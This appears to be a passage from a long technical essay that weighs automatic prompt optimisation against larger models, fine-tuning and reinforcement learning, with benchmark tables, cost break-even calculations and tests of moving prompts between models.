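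| PUPA | 80.82 | 91.85 | 78.57 | 94.47 | −2.25 | −13.28 | 2.62 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.33 | 32.00 | 49.33 | 59.33 | 22.00 | 17.33 | 27.33 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.95 | 58.20 | 64.13 | 9.50 | 6.25 | 12.18 |
| Average | 45.23 | 54.85 | 53.03 | 65.22 | 7.80 | −1.82 | 10.37 |

On average, optimised Qwen3 8B beat plain GPT-4.1 mini by 1.82 points. Optimising both models increased GPT-4.1 mini's lead from 7.80 points to 10.37.

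The 1.82-point win depends on HotpotQA, where optimised Qwen3 8B scored 24.33 points more than plain GPT-4.1 mini. On the other five benchmarks, optimised Qwen3 8B was 2.70 points behind on average. HotpotQA is the benchmark with the uninformative seed prompts, and Qwen3 8B was ahead on it even before optimisation. Once GPT-4.1 mini also had a prompt that explained the task, it gained 31 points and took the lead.

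On AIME, Qwen3 8B gained 4.67 points but remained far behind even GPT-4.1 mini without prompt optimisation. The test has 30 problems, so the 5.33-point increase in the gap amounts to fewer than two problems and could be chance. The initial 22-point gap amounts to more than six problems.

HoVer is the only benchmark where the gap closed. Qwen3 8B gained 17 points there and GPT-4.1 mini gained 5.34, which left Qwen3 8B slightly ahead. But when Agrawal and colleagues let GEPA merge candidates, GPT-4.1 mini led by 5 points, 56.67 to 51.67.

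The gap also grew with the other two optimisers tested on both models. With MIPROv2, Qwen3 8B averaged 47.84 and GPT-4.1 mini 58.67, a gap of 10.83. With GEPA and merging, the averages were 52.40 and 66.36, a gap of 13.96. Optimised Qwen3 8B did not reach plain GPT-4.1 mini's 53.03 in either case, so it beat the unoptimised larger model with only one of the three optimisers.

Each model wrote its own prompts in these tests, so GPT-4.1 mini may have benefited from writing better prompts as well as following them better. GPT-4.1 mini averaged 62.03 with the prompts that Qwen3 8B had written for itself, 7.18 points above Qwen3 8B with the same prompts. That is close to the original gap of 7.80, so the gap widened because of the prompts that GPT-4.1 mini wrote for itself. Those prompts may have been better in general, or they may only have suited GPT-4.1 mini better. The experiment can't show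 which, because nobody tested them on Qwen3 8B.

A gap in points can also look small when both scores are high. On PUPA, which penalises leaks of private information, optimised Qwen3 8B scores 2.62 points below optimised GPT-4.1 mini. But Qwen3 8B loses 8.15 points out of 100 and GPT-4.1 mini loses 5.53, so the smaller model loses nearly one and a half times as many. Across all six benchmarks, GEPA recovered 18% of the points Qwen3 8B lost before optimisation and 26% of those GPT-4.1 mini lost.

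### Tests where the gap narrowed

The two-model study by Giummarra and colleagues, described in the previous section, had the opposite result on competition mathematics. With a one-line prompt, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved six more of the 250 MATH-500 problems than Qwen3.8-27B, but with GEPA's prompts it solved only one more. Both models scored about 0.90 after optimisation, which left little room for a gap, and a change of five problems could easily be chance. It is also debatable which model is larger, because DeepSeek V4 Flash has ten times as many weights as Qwen3.8-27B but uses only half as many at any one time.

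*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, published in October 2026, compared more models. It used 1,118 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, half for optimisation and half for testing. Each puzzle takes one to five moves. The model receives the position as text with a list of legal moves, chooses one move at a time, and solves the puzzle only if every move matches the reference solution. All the models started from the instruction "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move."

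The experimenters ran six optimisers on eight models, up to three times each, for a total of 141 runs. For each model, the table gives the average percentage of test puzzles solved with the seed prompt and with the best optimiser.

| Model | Cost per 1,000 moves, seed prompt | Seed prompt | Best optimiser | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor | $1.677 | 31.90 | 32.74 | +0.84 |
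| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.920 | 31.72 | 31.48 | −0.24 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | $0.169 | 26.30 | 33.87 | +7.57 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.559 | 14.49 | 16.28 | +1.79 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.707 | 11.63 | 12.28 | +0.65 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | $0.231 | 8.47 | 10.44 | +1.97 |
| Jev 1.13 | $0.036 | 7.27 | 9.30 | +2.03 |
| GPT-4o Mini | $0.071 | 5.84 | 5.90 | +0.06 |

Optimisation moved Flash Lite from third place to first, ahead of two models that cost about ten times as much per move. All three models went through the same optimisers, so the comparison is like for like. Flash Lite's lead over Muse Spark is only about one point, roughly the variation between runs, but its lead over Luna is clearer. The experimenters picked each model's best optimiser by its test score, which inflates the gains a little. That doesn't explain Flash Lite's improvement, since four optimisers each raised its score by 6 to 8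 points.

The other five models stayed in the same order, and the gaps between them barely changed. DeepSeek V4 Pro led Qwen3.8 27B by 6.02 points before optimisation and 5.84 after it.

No optimiser raised Luna's average. Two returned the seed prompt in every run, and one that added worked examples lowered Luna's score by 8.5 points. Luna writes about 1,500 tokens per move and Muse Spark about 8,200, so they may have had little to gain from a prompt because they already reason at length, as with the reasoning models in the previous section. Flash Lite writes only 14 tokens per move, but short answers don't explain why it did so well, because Haiku, DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT-4o Mini answered in 12 to 15 tokens and gained less than 2 points each.

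Flash Lite also remained far behind the larger Gemini 3.5 Flash, which solved 55.40% of the puzzles with the seed prompt. Flash Lite's gain closed about a quarter of the 29-point gap. The experimenters did not optimise a prompt for Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the gap with optimised prompts for both models is unknown. They also let it think for longer than Flash Lite (it wrote 944 tokens per move), which probably accounts for some of its lead.

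The gap in actual play hardly narrowed. The experimenters had the models play up to ten moves from ten starting positions against Stockfish, a strong chess engine, and measured in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn's value) how much worse each move was than the engine's choice. Flash Lite lost an average of 56.0 centipawns per move with the seed prompt and 52.7 with the optimised one, a difference well within the variation between runs. Gemini 3.5 Flash lost 17.9. The optimised prompt made Flash Lite better at puzzles, which always contain a winning idea, but not noticeably better at ordinary positions.

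### When the gap is mostly a formatting problem

In *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing* (July 2026), a small model appears to nearly match a larger one. The task is to label a question as law, finance or healthcare, or to reject it as unsafe or off-topic. The score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on legitimate questions and the accuracy on questions the model should reject, so a model cannot score well by rejecting everything.

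The table compares seven small models with the best large model, Gemma 3 27B, which scored 96.01 with a plain prompt. The "best prompt" column gives the highest score from four prompting strategies, including the original plain prompt.

| Model | Plain prompt | Best prompt | Gap to Gemma 3 27B, before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 94.55 | 95.74 | 1.46 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 93.81 | 94.19 | 2.20 | 1.82 |
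| Qwen3.5 4B | 92.97 | 92.97 | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 90.58 | 90.58 | 5.43 | 5.43 |
| Mistral 7B | 81.79 | 90.87 | 14.22 | 5.14 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 60.35 | 67.79 | 35.66 | 28.22 |
| Granite 4 Tiny | 54.29 | 83.05 | 41.72 | 12.96 |

Prompt optimisation narrowed the gap between Qwen3.5 9B and a model three times its size from 1.46 points to 0.27, but the gap was small to begin with. Models with 12, 27 and 70 billion parameters scored within half a point of one another on this task, so larger models had little advantage for a better prompt to offset.

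The models that improved a lot had been rejecting too many questions. Granite 4 Tiny rejected 99.75% of the questions it should have rejected but correctly labelled only 37.29% of the legitimate ones. The experimenters think it understood the subjects but did not reliably commit to one of the permitted labels. Worked examples raised its accuracy on legitimate questions to 94.88%, slightly above Gemma 3 27B's 94.69%. They also cut its accuracy on questions it should reject to 67.18%, so it let about a third of them through, which would be a problem for a company using it as a safety filter. The plainer prompt that gave Granite its best score had the same drawback to a lesser degree.

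GEPA did not produce the best prompt for any of these models, though it came close for Qwen3.5 9B, scoring 95.58 against 95.74 for worked examples. For Mistral 7B, GEPA started from the prompt with worked examples, which scored 90.87, and finished at 82.94. It used only 30 validation examples, so it may have picked a worse prompt by chance. The experiment used GEPA's smallest standard budget and ran each configuration once, so this is weak evidence against GEPA. It also did not optimise the larger models' prompts, so the results address only the first comparison.

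### When optimisation does not help the small model

*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* compared four approaches on GPT-4o mini, using six benchmarks with 200 test questions each. The plain prompt averaged 74.50%, while the optimised prompts averaged between 74.00% and 74.25%, depending on how many examples the optimiser had. The paper tested only this one small model, so it cannot measure the gap to larger models, but it does show that prompt optimisation may do nothing to close it.

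Adding worked examples did better. A fixed set of 200 examples raised the average to 77.83%. For each question, the best method retrieved the five most similar of 300 stored examples and added them to the prompt, which raised the average to 78.33%. Its largest gain was on elementary mathematics, where the score rose from 54.5% to 66.0%, compared with 56.0% for the best optimised prompt.

The experimenters found no statistically significant differences, but they compared only the best and second-best configurations on each benchmark. Their tests therefore don't rule out an advantage for retrieved examples over the plain prompt. The optimiser was also fairly weak, since GPT-4o mini wrote its own prompts for at most three rounds. It started from a reasonable prompt that specified the output format. The starting prompt affects how much of a gap an optimiser seems to close, because a poor prompt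 leaves easy gains for both models.

### Passing the hard cases to a larger model

Some systems use a small model for most of the work and a larger one for the rest. *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026) describes an experiment on a banking benchmark with three budget settings. The method adapts the instructions to each model's typical failures and, in one configuration, also sends difficult situations to a larger model. The costs cover running the models but not developer time, and the method needs a way to tell successful runs from failed ones.

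Routing can account for much of the result in a system like this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a small model costs 2% as much per task as a large one and solves 85% of tasks, while the large one solves 90%. The system tries every task with the small model and then passes 5% of them to the large model, so it costs 2% + 5% = 7% as much as using the large model for everything. If the small model failed all the tasks that were passed on and the large one solves them, the system reaches 90% without any improvement to the prompt.

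A real system cannot identify those tasks perfectly, so it would route more tasks to the larger model or accept a lower score. But the example shows why a result that combines prompt optimisation with routing is not evidence that the prompt replaced scale. Measuring the prompt's contribution would require the small model's score with the optimised prompt and no routing, and the score with routing and the plain prompt.

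Routing is still a sensible way to save money. In the example, the company pays for the larger model only on the tasks where it makes a difference, and can improve the small model's prompt as well.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Points on one benchmark are hard to compare with points on another, so Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed converting every improvement into training compute. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the new technique.

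Let $P(C)$ be the score of a model trained with compute $C$, and $P_e(C)$ its score with the technique, which could be a better prompt. The calculation finds the compute $C'$ at which a model without the technique would do equally well:

$$P(C') = P_e(C), \qquad \text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

If a prompt raises a model's score as much as training the model with five times the compute would, the compute-equivalent gain is 5. This definition assumes that developers train every model as efficiently as possible for its budget and that the models belong to the same family, because the relation between compute and score differs between families.

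Davidson and colleagues relied entirely on published results, looking for cases where a model with a technique beat a larger model without it. This usually gives only a lower bound on the gain, meaning the increase in training compute that would help as much as the technique. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. Training Toolformer's base model took about $1.5 \times 10^{22}$ operations and training GPT-3 about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$, so the gain on those tests was more than 20-fold.

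They made two estimates for prompting:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model, compared with a plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A few worked examples in the prompt | More than 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and lower on other benchmarks | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |

Most of the other techniques in the study had gains above 5. Epoch AI's summary of the study, under the same title, gives a typical range of 5 to 30. The prompting techniques need no further training, so they look like a very cheap replacement for scale.

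These estimates have several weaknesses. They depend heavily on how quickly the benchmark score rises with compute. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds $a$ points, so that $P(C) = c + a\log_{10} C$ for some constant $c$. If a prompt adds $\Delta$ points, then

$$c + a\log_{10} C' = c + a\log_{10} C + \Delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{C'}{C} = 10^{\Delta/a}$$

A 5-point improvement has a compute-equivalent gain of about 3 when $a = 10$ and 100 when $a = 2.5$. A prompt can therefore have a very large compute-equivalent gain on a benchmark where larger models hardly do better. If the prompt supplies a fact that is not in the training data, such as a company's cancellation rule, no amount of ordinary training compute would match it, so the gain has no finite value.

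A gain on one benchmark is also weak evidence of the model's general ability. Davidson and colleagues point out that extra training compute tends to improve a model at many things, while many of the techniques help in only one area. They have little confidence in the individual estimates, partly because the published experiments often differed in other ways too, but they think the estimates are informative as a group.

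The measure has the same limitation as the first comparison in this section, because it compares an improved model with a larger one that lacks the improvement. A compute-equivalent gain of 9 means that a model with the technique matches a plain model trained with nine times the compute, but the technique can be used on the larger model too. Davidson and colleagues report that asking for step-by-step reasoning typically helps larger models more. If so, the gap would widen when both models use it, even if the compute-equivalent gain were large.

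Finally, the two prompting estimates are old and come from models that, unlike many current ones, did not reason at length unless a prompt asked them to. Both techniques are simple enough to write by hand, and the study did not cover automatic prompt optimisers. The calculation is hard to repeat for current models because companies seldom publish training compute and, as Kaplan argues, better algorithms now explain more of the progress than extra compute does.

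### Substitute or complement

In economists' terms, a better prompt and a larger model are substitutes if having one reduces the gain from adding the other, and complements if the two together give more than the sum of their separate gains. If they were pure substitutes, a company that had one would gain little from adding the other.

The table shows the results of this test for four pairs of models. Each entry is the gain in points over the score of that row's smaller or cheaper model with its seed prompt.

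| Benchmark and models | Switch model only | Optimise prompt only | Sum of the two | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IE Bench: gpt-oss-120b to Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 8.5 |
| GEPA's six benchmarks: Qwen3 8B to GPT-4.1 mini | 7.8 | 9.6 | 17.4 | 20.0 |
| MATH-500: Qwen3.8-27B to DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2.4 | 7.6 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| Chess puzzles: Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite to GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.4 | 7.6 | 13.0 | 5.4 |

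In the first two rows, optimising the prompt and switching to the larger model together gave more than the sum of their separate gains, so they were complements, while in the last two rows they were substitutes. In the chess row, Luna's gain from optimisation is set to zero because a developer could keep the seed prompt if the optimiser found nothing better.

Prompt optimisation may help stronger models more because optimised prompts tend to be long and full of rules, and a stronger model may follow more of them correctly. It may also have more abilities for the instructions to draw on. Davidson and colleagues note that many techniques only start to work once a model is large enough, which is an extreme case of prompts and scale being complements. Prompts and scale act as substitutes when both fix the same errors. For instance, a larger model may guess the right output format from a vague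 prompt, so it gains less when the prompt specifies the format. They also look like substitutes when scores approach the maximum, because neither model can improve much further.

In all four rows, optimising the small model's prompt gave a larger gain than switching to the other model with a plain prompt, so the prompt is a good place to start for a company that has tried neither. But a company that then wants to know whether a larger model is worth the money has to optimise a prompt for that model too. In the first two rows, the larger model's advantage grew to 4.2 and 10.4 points when both prompts were optimised. Comparing its plain prompt with the small model's optimised one would have suggested that the advantage had disappeared.

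## Costs, transfer between models, and comparison with training the weights

Moving work to a small model with an optimised prompt saves a little money on each request, but the developer must first pay for the prompt search and the labelled examples it needs. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many requests the prompt will handle before the model or the task changes. A developer who can train the small model's weights could spend the money on that instead.

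### The break-even point

Let $C$ be the cost of preparing the prompt, $c_L$ the cost of one request to the larger model, and $c_S$ the cost of one request to the small model with its optimised prompt. The savings cover the preparation after

$$N^* = \frac{C}{c_L - c_S}$$

requests.

The company from the first section sorts a million customer messages a month, with 400 input tokens and 5 output tokens each. At the rates in Anthropic's *Pricing*, a request with the plain prompt costs $0.0034 on Claude Fable 5.2 and $0.0000425 on Claude Haiku 5.5. If the optimised prompt adds 1,000 input tokens, a request to Haiku 5.5 costs $0.0001425.

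The preparation costs below use invented quantities and wages, with current token prices.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 3,000 rollouts on Haiku 5.5, and 80 calls to Fable 5.2 as the optimiser model | $10 |
| Labelling 600 messages for the training, validation and test sets, at a minute each and $30 an hour | $300 |
| Two days of a developer's time at $600 a day | $1,200 |
| Total | $1,510 |

The company saves $0.0034 − $0.0001425 = $0.0032575 per request, so it breaks even after about 464,000 messages, or two weeks. OpenAI's enterprise prices have a similar spread, from $0.10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Luna to $10 for GPT-6 Astra, and the company would break even after about 368,000 messages at those prices.

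The longer prompt more than triples the cost of a Haiku request but reduces the saving by only 3%, because Fable costs so much more. Extra tokens matter more when the two models are close in price. If the company had been using Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead of Fable, it would need 2.1 million messages to break even, and 8,000 extra prompt tokens would use up almost the whole saving. Prompt caching reduces the cost of a longer prompt. The provider stores its processed copy of the instructions, which are the same in every request, and on Haiku charges a tenth of the normal input price to reuse it.

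A longer prompt can also push a request into a higher price band. Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much for the whole request when the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. Adding 1,500 tokens of instructions to a 99,000-token document would raise the input cost from about 1 cent to 5 cents.

The formula leaves out the cost of mistakes, which can be much larger than the cost of tokens. Suppose the small model mislabels one more message per hundred than the large one, and each mistake takes $1 of staff time to fix. That adds $0.01 per message, three times the saving, so the company would never break even. When requests are this cheap, even a small remaining gap in accuracy matters more than the price of the model.

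When requests are short, the search is usually a small part of the preparation cost. Agrawal and colleagues spent $86 running GEPA on all six of their benchmarks with GPT-4.1 mini, or about $14 each. Searches cost more for agents, which may read many files per task. The cloud company Upsun tests its code-review agent on 25 cases, all written by hand because synthetic ones did not work well. According to Upsun's *Prompts are the new legacy code*, one pass over those cases originally cost about $20, so validating ten candidates would have cost about $200.

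### Lifetime cost

Databricks made a similar calculation for its information-extraction test, in which an optimised gpt-oss-120b had beaten larger models that used plain prompts. It added the one-off cost of optimisation to the cost of serving requests. At 1,000 requests, optimisation made up a large share of the total. At 100,000, serving made up most of the total, and at 10 million the optimisation cost was too small to see on the chart.

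At 100,000 requests, gpt-oss-120b with GEPA cost about a tenth as much as the alternatives, both to optimise and to serve. Claude Opus 4.1 with GEPA cost the most, and Claude Sonnet 4 with GEPA cost about the same as a fine-tuned GPT-4.1. Databricks counted only optimisation and serving, so its totals leave out labelling and staff time. Those costs make up nearly all of the preparation in the customer-message example, and including them changes the result at 100,000 requests:

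| Messages | Fable 5.2, plain prompt | Haiku 5.5, optimised prompt, including preparation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $3.40 | $1,510 |
| 100,000 | $340 | $1,524 |
| 10 million | $34,000 | $2,935 |

A company that already has labelled examples, perhaps from testing its software, would break even much sooner. A company with only a few thousand requests should probably use the large model, unless it has another reason to prefer a small one, such as privacy.

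### Other ways to cut the bill

The saving also depends on whether the company is overpaying for the larger model. Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, reports cutting the cost of running Claude Opus 5.5 on four public benchmarks by 24% to 73%, with little or no change in scores. The savings came from caching, shorter inputs and outputs, a half-price service for work that can wait, and a lower setting for effort, which controls how much the model thinks and does before it answers. If the company in the example used the half-price service for both models, its saving per message would halve and its break-even point would double to about 927,000 messages.

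Martin also let Claude search over the model, the effort setting and the prompt together. The task was to handle customer support tickets, and the starting point was Claude Opus 4.8 at high effort. The search went as follows:

1. Claude switched to Opus 5 at low effort and removed instructions that the newer model did not need. Accuracy on the training tickets was 98.9%, above the starting setup's, at 2.6 cents per ticket.
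2. It tried the smaller Sonnet 5 at low effort. The cost fell to 1 cent, but accuracy fell to 88.9%.
3. It read the tickets that Sonnet 5 had got wrong and added rules about routing and refund limits. Accuracy returned to 98.9% at the same cost.

Here the better prompt replaced a larger model, since the added rules let Sonnet 5 match Opus 5 for less than half the price. On tickets that Claude had not seen, the final setup scored 90.5%, up from 78.6% for the original, and cost about a fifth as much. Huxiu's account of Martin's later talk gives a 90% cost reduction for what appears to be the same example, and neither account explains the difference.

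The accuracy figures are less certain than the savings, because there were only 14 unseen tickets and the improvement was equivalent to fewer than two of them. The final setup also scored 8 points lower on those tickets than on the training tickets, which suggests that some of the new rules overfitted the training tickets. Opus 5 already scored near the maximum, so the test could not show whether it would have stayed ahead on harder tickets.

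### Comparison with reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Qwen3 8B answered four questions 12 times each in every training step, for a total of 24,000 rollouts over 500 steps.

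| Benchmark | Seed prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

GEPA scored higher on five of the six benchmarks and used about a sixth as many rollouts on average. The paper's headline figure of up to 35 times fewer rollouts is for IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. Its lead on LiveBench-Math is less than one question, so that result is effectively a tie.

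GRPO scored 6 points higher than GEPA on AIME, a difference of fewer than two of the 30 problems. This could be chance, but it fits the evidence in the earlier sections that prompts add little on hard mathematics. On HotpotQA, GEPA could add what the seed prompt left out, while GRPO had to teach the model the same thing through scores alone and gained one point.

GRPO may have done badly partly because it had a small budget. Agrawal and colleagues mention that recent projects use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts, and a 1-point gain after 24,000 rollouts suggests that the model had hardly begun to learn. The comparison therefore shows which method does better with little data and computation, but not which would do better with a large budget.

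They also used a low-cost form of training called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix $W$, the model uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling number and $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices with $r$ rows and $r$ columns respectively. Agrawal and colleagues set $r$ to 16. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, under 1%. This needs much less memory, but it limits how the weights can change and might have held GRPO back.

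To check whether LoRA explained GEPA's lead, Agrawal and colleagues also trained all the weights on a simplified version of HoVer, using eight graphics cards. The lead was about the same as before, so LoRA is unlikely to explain the result on HoVer. They did not repeat the check on AIME or any other benchmark.

The cost difference was large but not prohibitive. Agrawal told VentureBeat that GEPA optimised one question-answering system in about three hours for less than $20, while GRPO took 24 hours and about $300 in computing time. In the customer-message example, an extra $280 would raise the preparation cost by less than a fifth. A trained model would also keep its short prompt, saving 1,000 tokens on every request. The expertise needed to train and host the model may cost more than the computing time.

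### Comparison with supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of correct outputs. Databricks compared it with GEPA on GPT-4.1, using part of its information-extraction benchmark.

| Method | Gain over plain GPT-4.1 (points) | Serving cost, with fine-tuning alone as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.9 | 1 |
| GEPA | 2.1 | about 0.8 |
| Fine-tuning, then GEPA | 4.8 | about 1.22 |

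The 0.2-point difference between GEPA and fine-tuning is too small to mean much. Combining the two produced a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains, which suggests that they corrected different errors. GEPA was cheaper to run despite its longer prompts because OpenAI charges more per token for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 than for the standard one. That advantage would disappear for a company running its own open model, because a fine-tuned version costs the same per token.

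The choice of model mattered more than either method. With GEPA alone, gpt-oss-120b scored about the same as GPT-4.1 with both fine-tuning and GEPA, and it cost a fifteenth as much to serve.

Fine-tuning has a clearer advantage for small models in grammar correction. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, optimised prompts for correcting English learners' sentences without rewriting anything that was already right. The score is

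$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25\,P + R}$$

where precision $P$ and recall $R$ are worked out as for F1, but from the model's edits instead of its words. Unlike F1, it gives precision more weight, so it penalises unnecessary changes more than missed errors.

With its best prompt, Google's large Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.32 on one test set, and a fine-tuned Gemma 2 with 27 billion weights scored 78.70. On an older test set, Gemini scored 67.08 and a fine-tuned Mistral model with 7 billion weights scored 70.26. Qwen3-8B, about the same size as the Mistral model, scored 59.76 with a prompt optimised for it. Training may not explain all of the 10-point gap between the two small models, because their base models differ. Still, prompting nearly matched fine-tuning only when the prompted model was much larger, so for this task a developer who wants a small model would probably do better to fine-tune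 one.

### Moving a prompt to another model

Developers often change models, so an optimised prompt is more useful if it also works on the next one. GPT-4.1 mini gained 9.00 points overall from GEPA prompts optimised for Qwen3 8B, three-quarters of what it gained from prompts optimised for itself. It gained 27.67 points on HotpotQA, where an explanation of the task should help almost any model, but only 2.04 on IFBench and 1.11 on LiveBench-Math.

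Karpo and Chernodub tested prompt transfer in every direction between four models. Claude Opus 4.6 revised the prompt one change at a time, with some guidance from a researcher, and tried about 100 candidates for each model. The table gives $F_{0.5}$ on the development set, which was also used to choose the prompts, so the scores slightly favour each model's own prompt.

| Prompt | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4.1 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
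|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 50.74 | 55.80 | 57.56 | 55.23 |
| Optimised for Qwen3-8B | 52.28 | 54.92 | 58.52 | 56.66 |
| Optimised for GPT-4.1 mini | 42.24 | 57.40 | 58.04 | 58.17 |
| Optimised for Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.52 | 56.97 | 59.47 | 58.22 |
| Optimised for Gemini 3 Flash | 23.64 | 54.13 | 58.36 | 59.04 |

Every model did best with its own prompt. Sonnet and Gemini also beat their starting-prompt scores with every prompt optimised for another model, while Qwen3-8B did worse with all of them. The Gemini prompt cut Qwen3-8B's score to 23.64, less than half of the 52.28 it reached with its own.

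With the starting prompt, Gemini made too many corrections, so the optimiser added instructions on which errors to fix, which to leave alone and how little punctuation to change. Qwen3-8B already made too few corrections, and with Gemini's prompt it found only 6.83% of the errors, down from about 30%. Part of the drop may also come from the number of sentences per request. Qwen3-8B worked best with five sentences at a time but received 15 with the borrowed prompts, and larger batches make it leave more sentences unchanged. However, the other two borrowed prompts also used batches of 15 and scored above 42, so Gemini's instructions must account for much of the damage.

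Transferring prompts to a larger model from the same company had mixed results. The prompt optimised on Gemini 3 Flash raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the main test set from 72.87 to 78.32, but the prompt optimised on Sonnet 4.6 made almost no difference to Claude Opus 4.6. A developer can therefore save money by optimising on the cheaper model and trying the result on the expensive one, but should compare it with the starting prompt before using it.

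In *Beyond the Answer*, Pandey, Ye and Li (2026) reach a more pessimistic conclusion from less evidence, that the gains often depend on behaviour specific to one model. They used a simplified GEPA to optimise prompts for DeepSeek-V3.2 on graduate-level science questions and on algebra proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a program can check. They then ran the prompts on three other models. The optimised prompts scored best on DeepSeek, but a handwritten prompt beat them on algebra with GLM 5 and on both tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

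However, all the scores are multiples of one thirty-sixth, so each test seems to have had 36 questions, and each of those three defeats was by one question. The optimised prompts did no worse than the search's starting prompt on any model, and GPT-5.4-mini solved four more algebra problems with the optimised prompt. The study shows that the gains did not carry over reliably, but it does not show that model-specific habits caused this.

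### How prompts age

Instructions that helped an older model can waste money or cause errors on its replacement. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes removing more than 80% of the standing instructions in Claude Code, its programming agent, for its newest large models, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. Some of the old rules contradicted each other or the user's request. Others, such as a rule against long comments in code, prevented bad mistakes by older models but were wrong in some cases. The prompt now has one sentence instructing the model to match the style of the surrounding code. Anthropic kept the instructions for reviewing and checking code, but moved them into separate files that the model opens when it needs them.

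Martin measured the damage from outdated instructions by planting them on purpose. He put one in each of six copies of a customer support prompt and moved them from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5. The move alone cut costs by about 18%, because the newer model's input is cheaper. Removing the outdated instructions cut them by another 9% and raised accuracy by about 2 points. Some of the planted text wasted tokens, such as an order to be as thorough as possible, which led to dozens of unnecessary searches. Other text did more harm:

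- Two contradictory rules about refunds made Opus 5.5 hold back four refunds that it owed, while it asked the customers to confirm.
- An instruction to reason in a written scratchpad clashed with the model's built-in thinking. On three tickets it wrote the command for an action inside its reasoning and never carried it out.
- A setting from an older generation made Anthropic's servers reject every request to route a ticket.

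Martin chose the faults, so the test shows what old instructions can do but not how common such problems are. Anthropic also profits when customers move to its newer models. Its advice to shorten prompts applies to large, recent models, and small ones may still need the detail. When Karpo and Chernodub optimised the prompt for Qwen3-8B, the optimiser kept the list of 25 error types and the worked examples, but it dropped the list for GPT-4.1 mini. A company that has shortened its prompt for a large model may therefore need to restore the rules if it later moves to a small one.

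The labelled examples stay useful longer than the prompt. If a better small model appears, the company sorting messages can reuse its 600 labels and repeat the search for about $10 in tokens plus some of the developer's time. Fine-tuned weights cannot move to a different model, so if the company had fine-tuned instead, it would have to repeat the training.

A test set can become tied to an old prompt. Upsun followed Anthropic's example and removed about 80% of its code reviewer's prompt, along with four extra agents that had each read the same code. Reviews on the same model cost less than half as much, and their quality did not change. At first, the shorter prompt failed several test cases that the old one had passed. In five of them, the old prompt had avoided a false alarm only because months of small fixes to pass the tests had left it with a phrase that happened to match the case. Upsun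 removed those five cases. That was reasonable if the phrase was useless elsewhere, but dropping cases that a new prompt fails also makes the new prompt look better. Fresh cases that neither prompt had influenced would have given a fairer comparison.

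## Building a success criterion when none is ready-made

The company that sorts customer messages has an answer key, because staff can give each message a correct label. Suppose it now wants a small model to write the replies as well. Many replies could be acceptable, and staff may disagree about which is best. An optimiser still needs a score for every output, so the company has to build a way to score replies. It can write rules for the parts a program can check, add several measurements together, or give a model judge written instructions for grading. It can also adjust the judge until its grades match those of staff.

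### Rules for the parts a program can check

DSPy's tutorial *Prompt Optimizing with GEPA* optimises a prompt for writing haiku, three-line poems of five, seven and five syllables, from a given location, season and mood. Its success criterion consists of eight checks, which cover the number of lines, the syllables in each line, use of the present tense, avoidance of the first person, repeated input words, adjectives, articles and the balance between kinds of word.

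GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, scored 78.1% with the one-line seed prompt and 90.1% with GEPA's prompt, which the larger GPT-5.4 wrote. GPT-5.4 scored 82.4% with an unoptimised prompt. The tutorial's claim that the optimised small model is better than the large one is based only on these scores, which measure how well the poems did on the eight checks.

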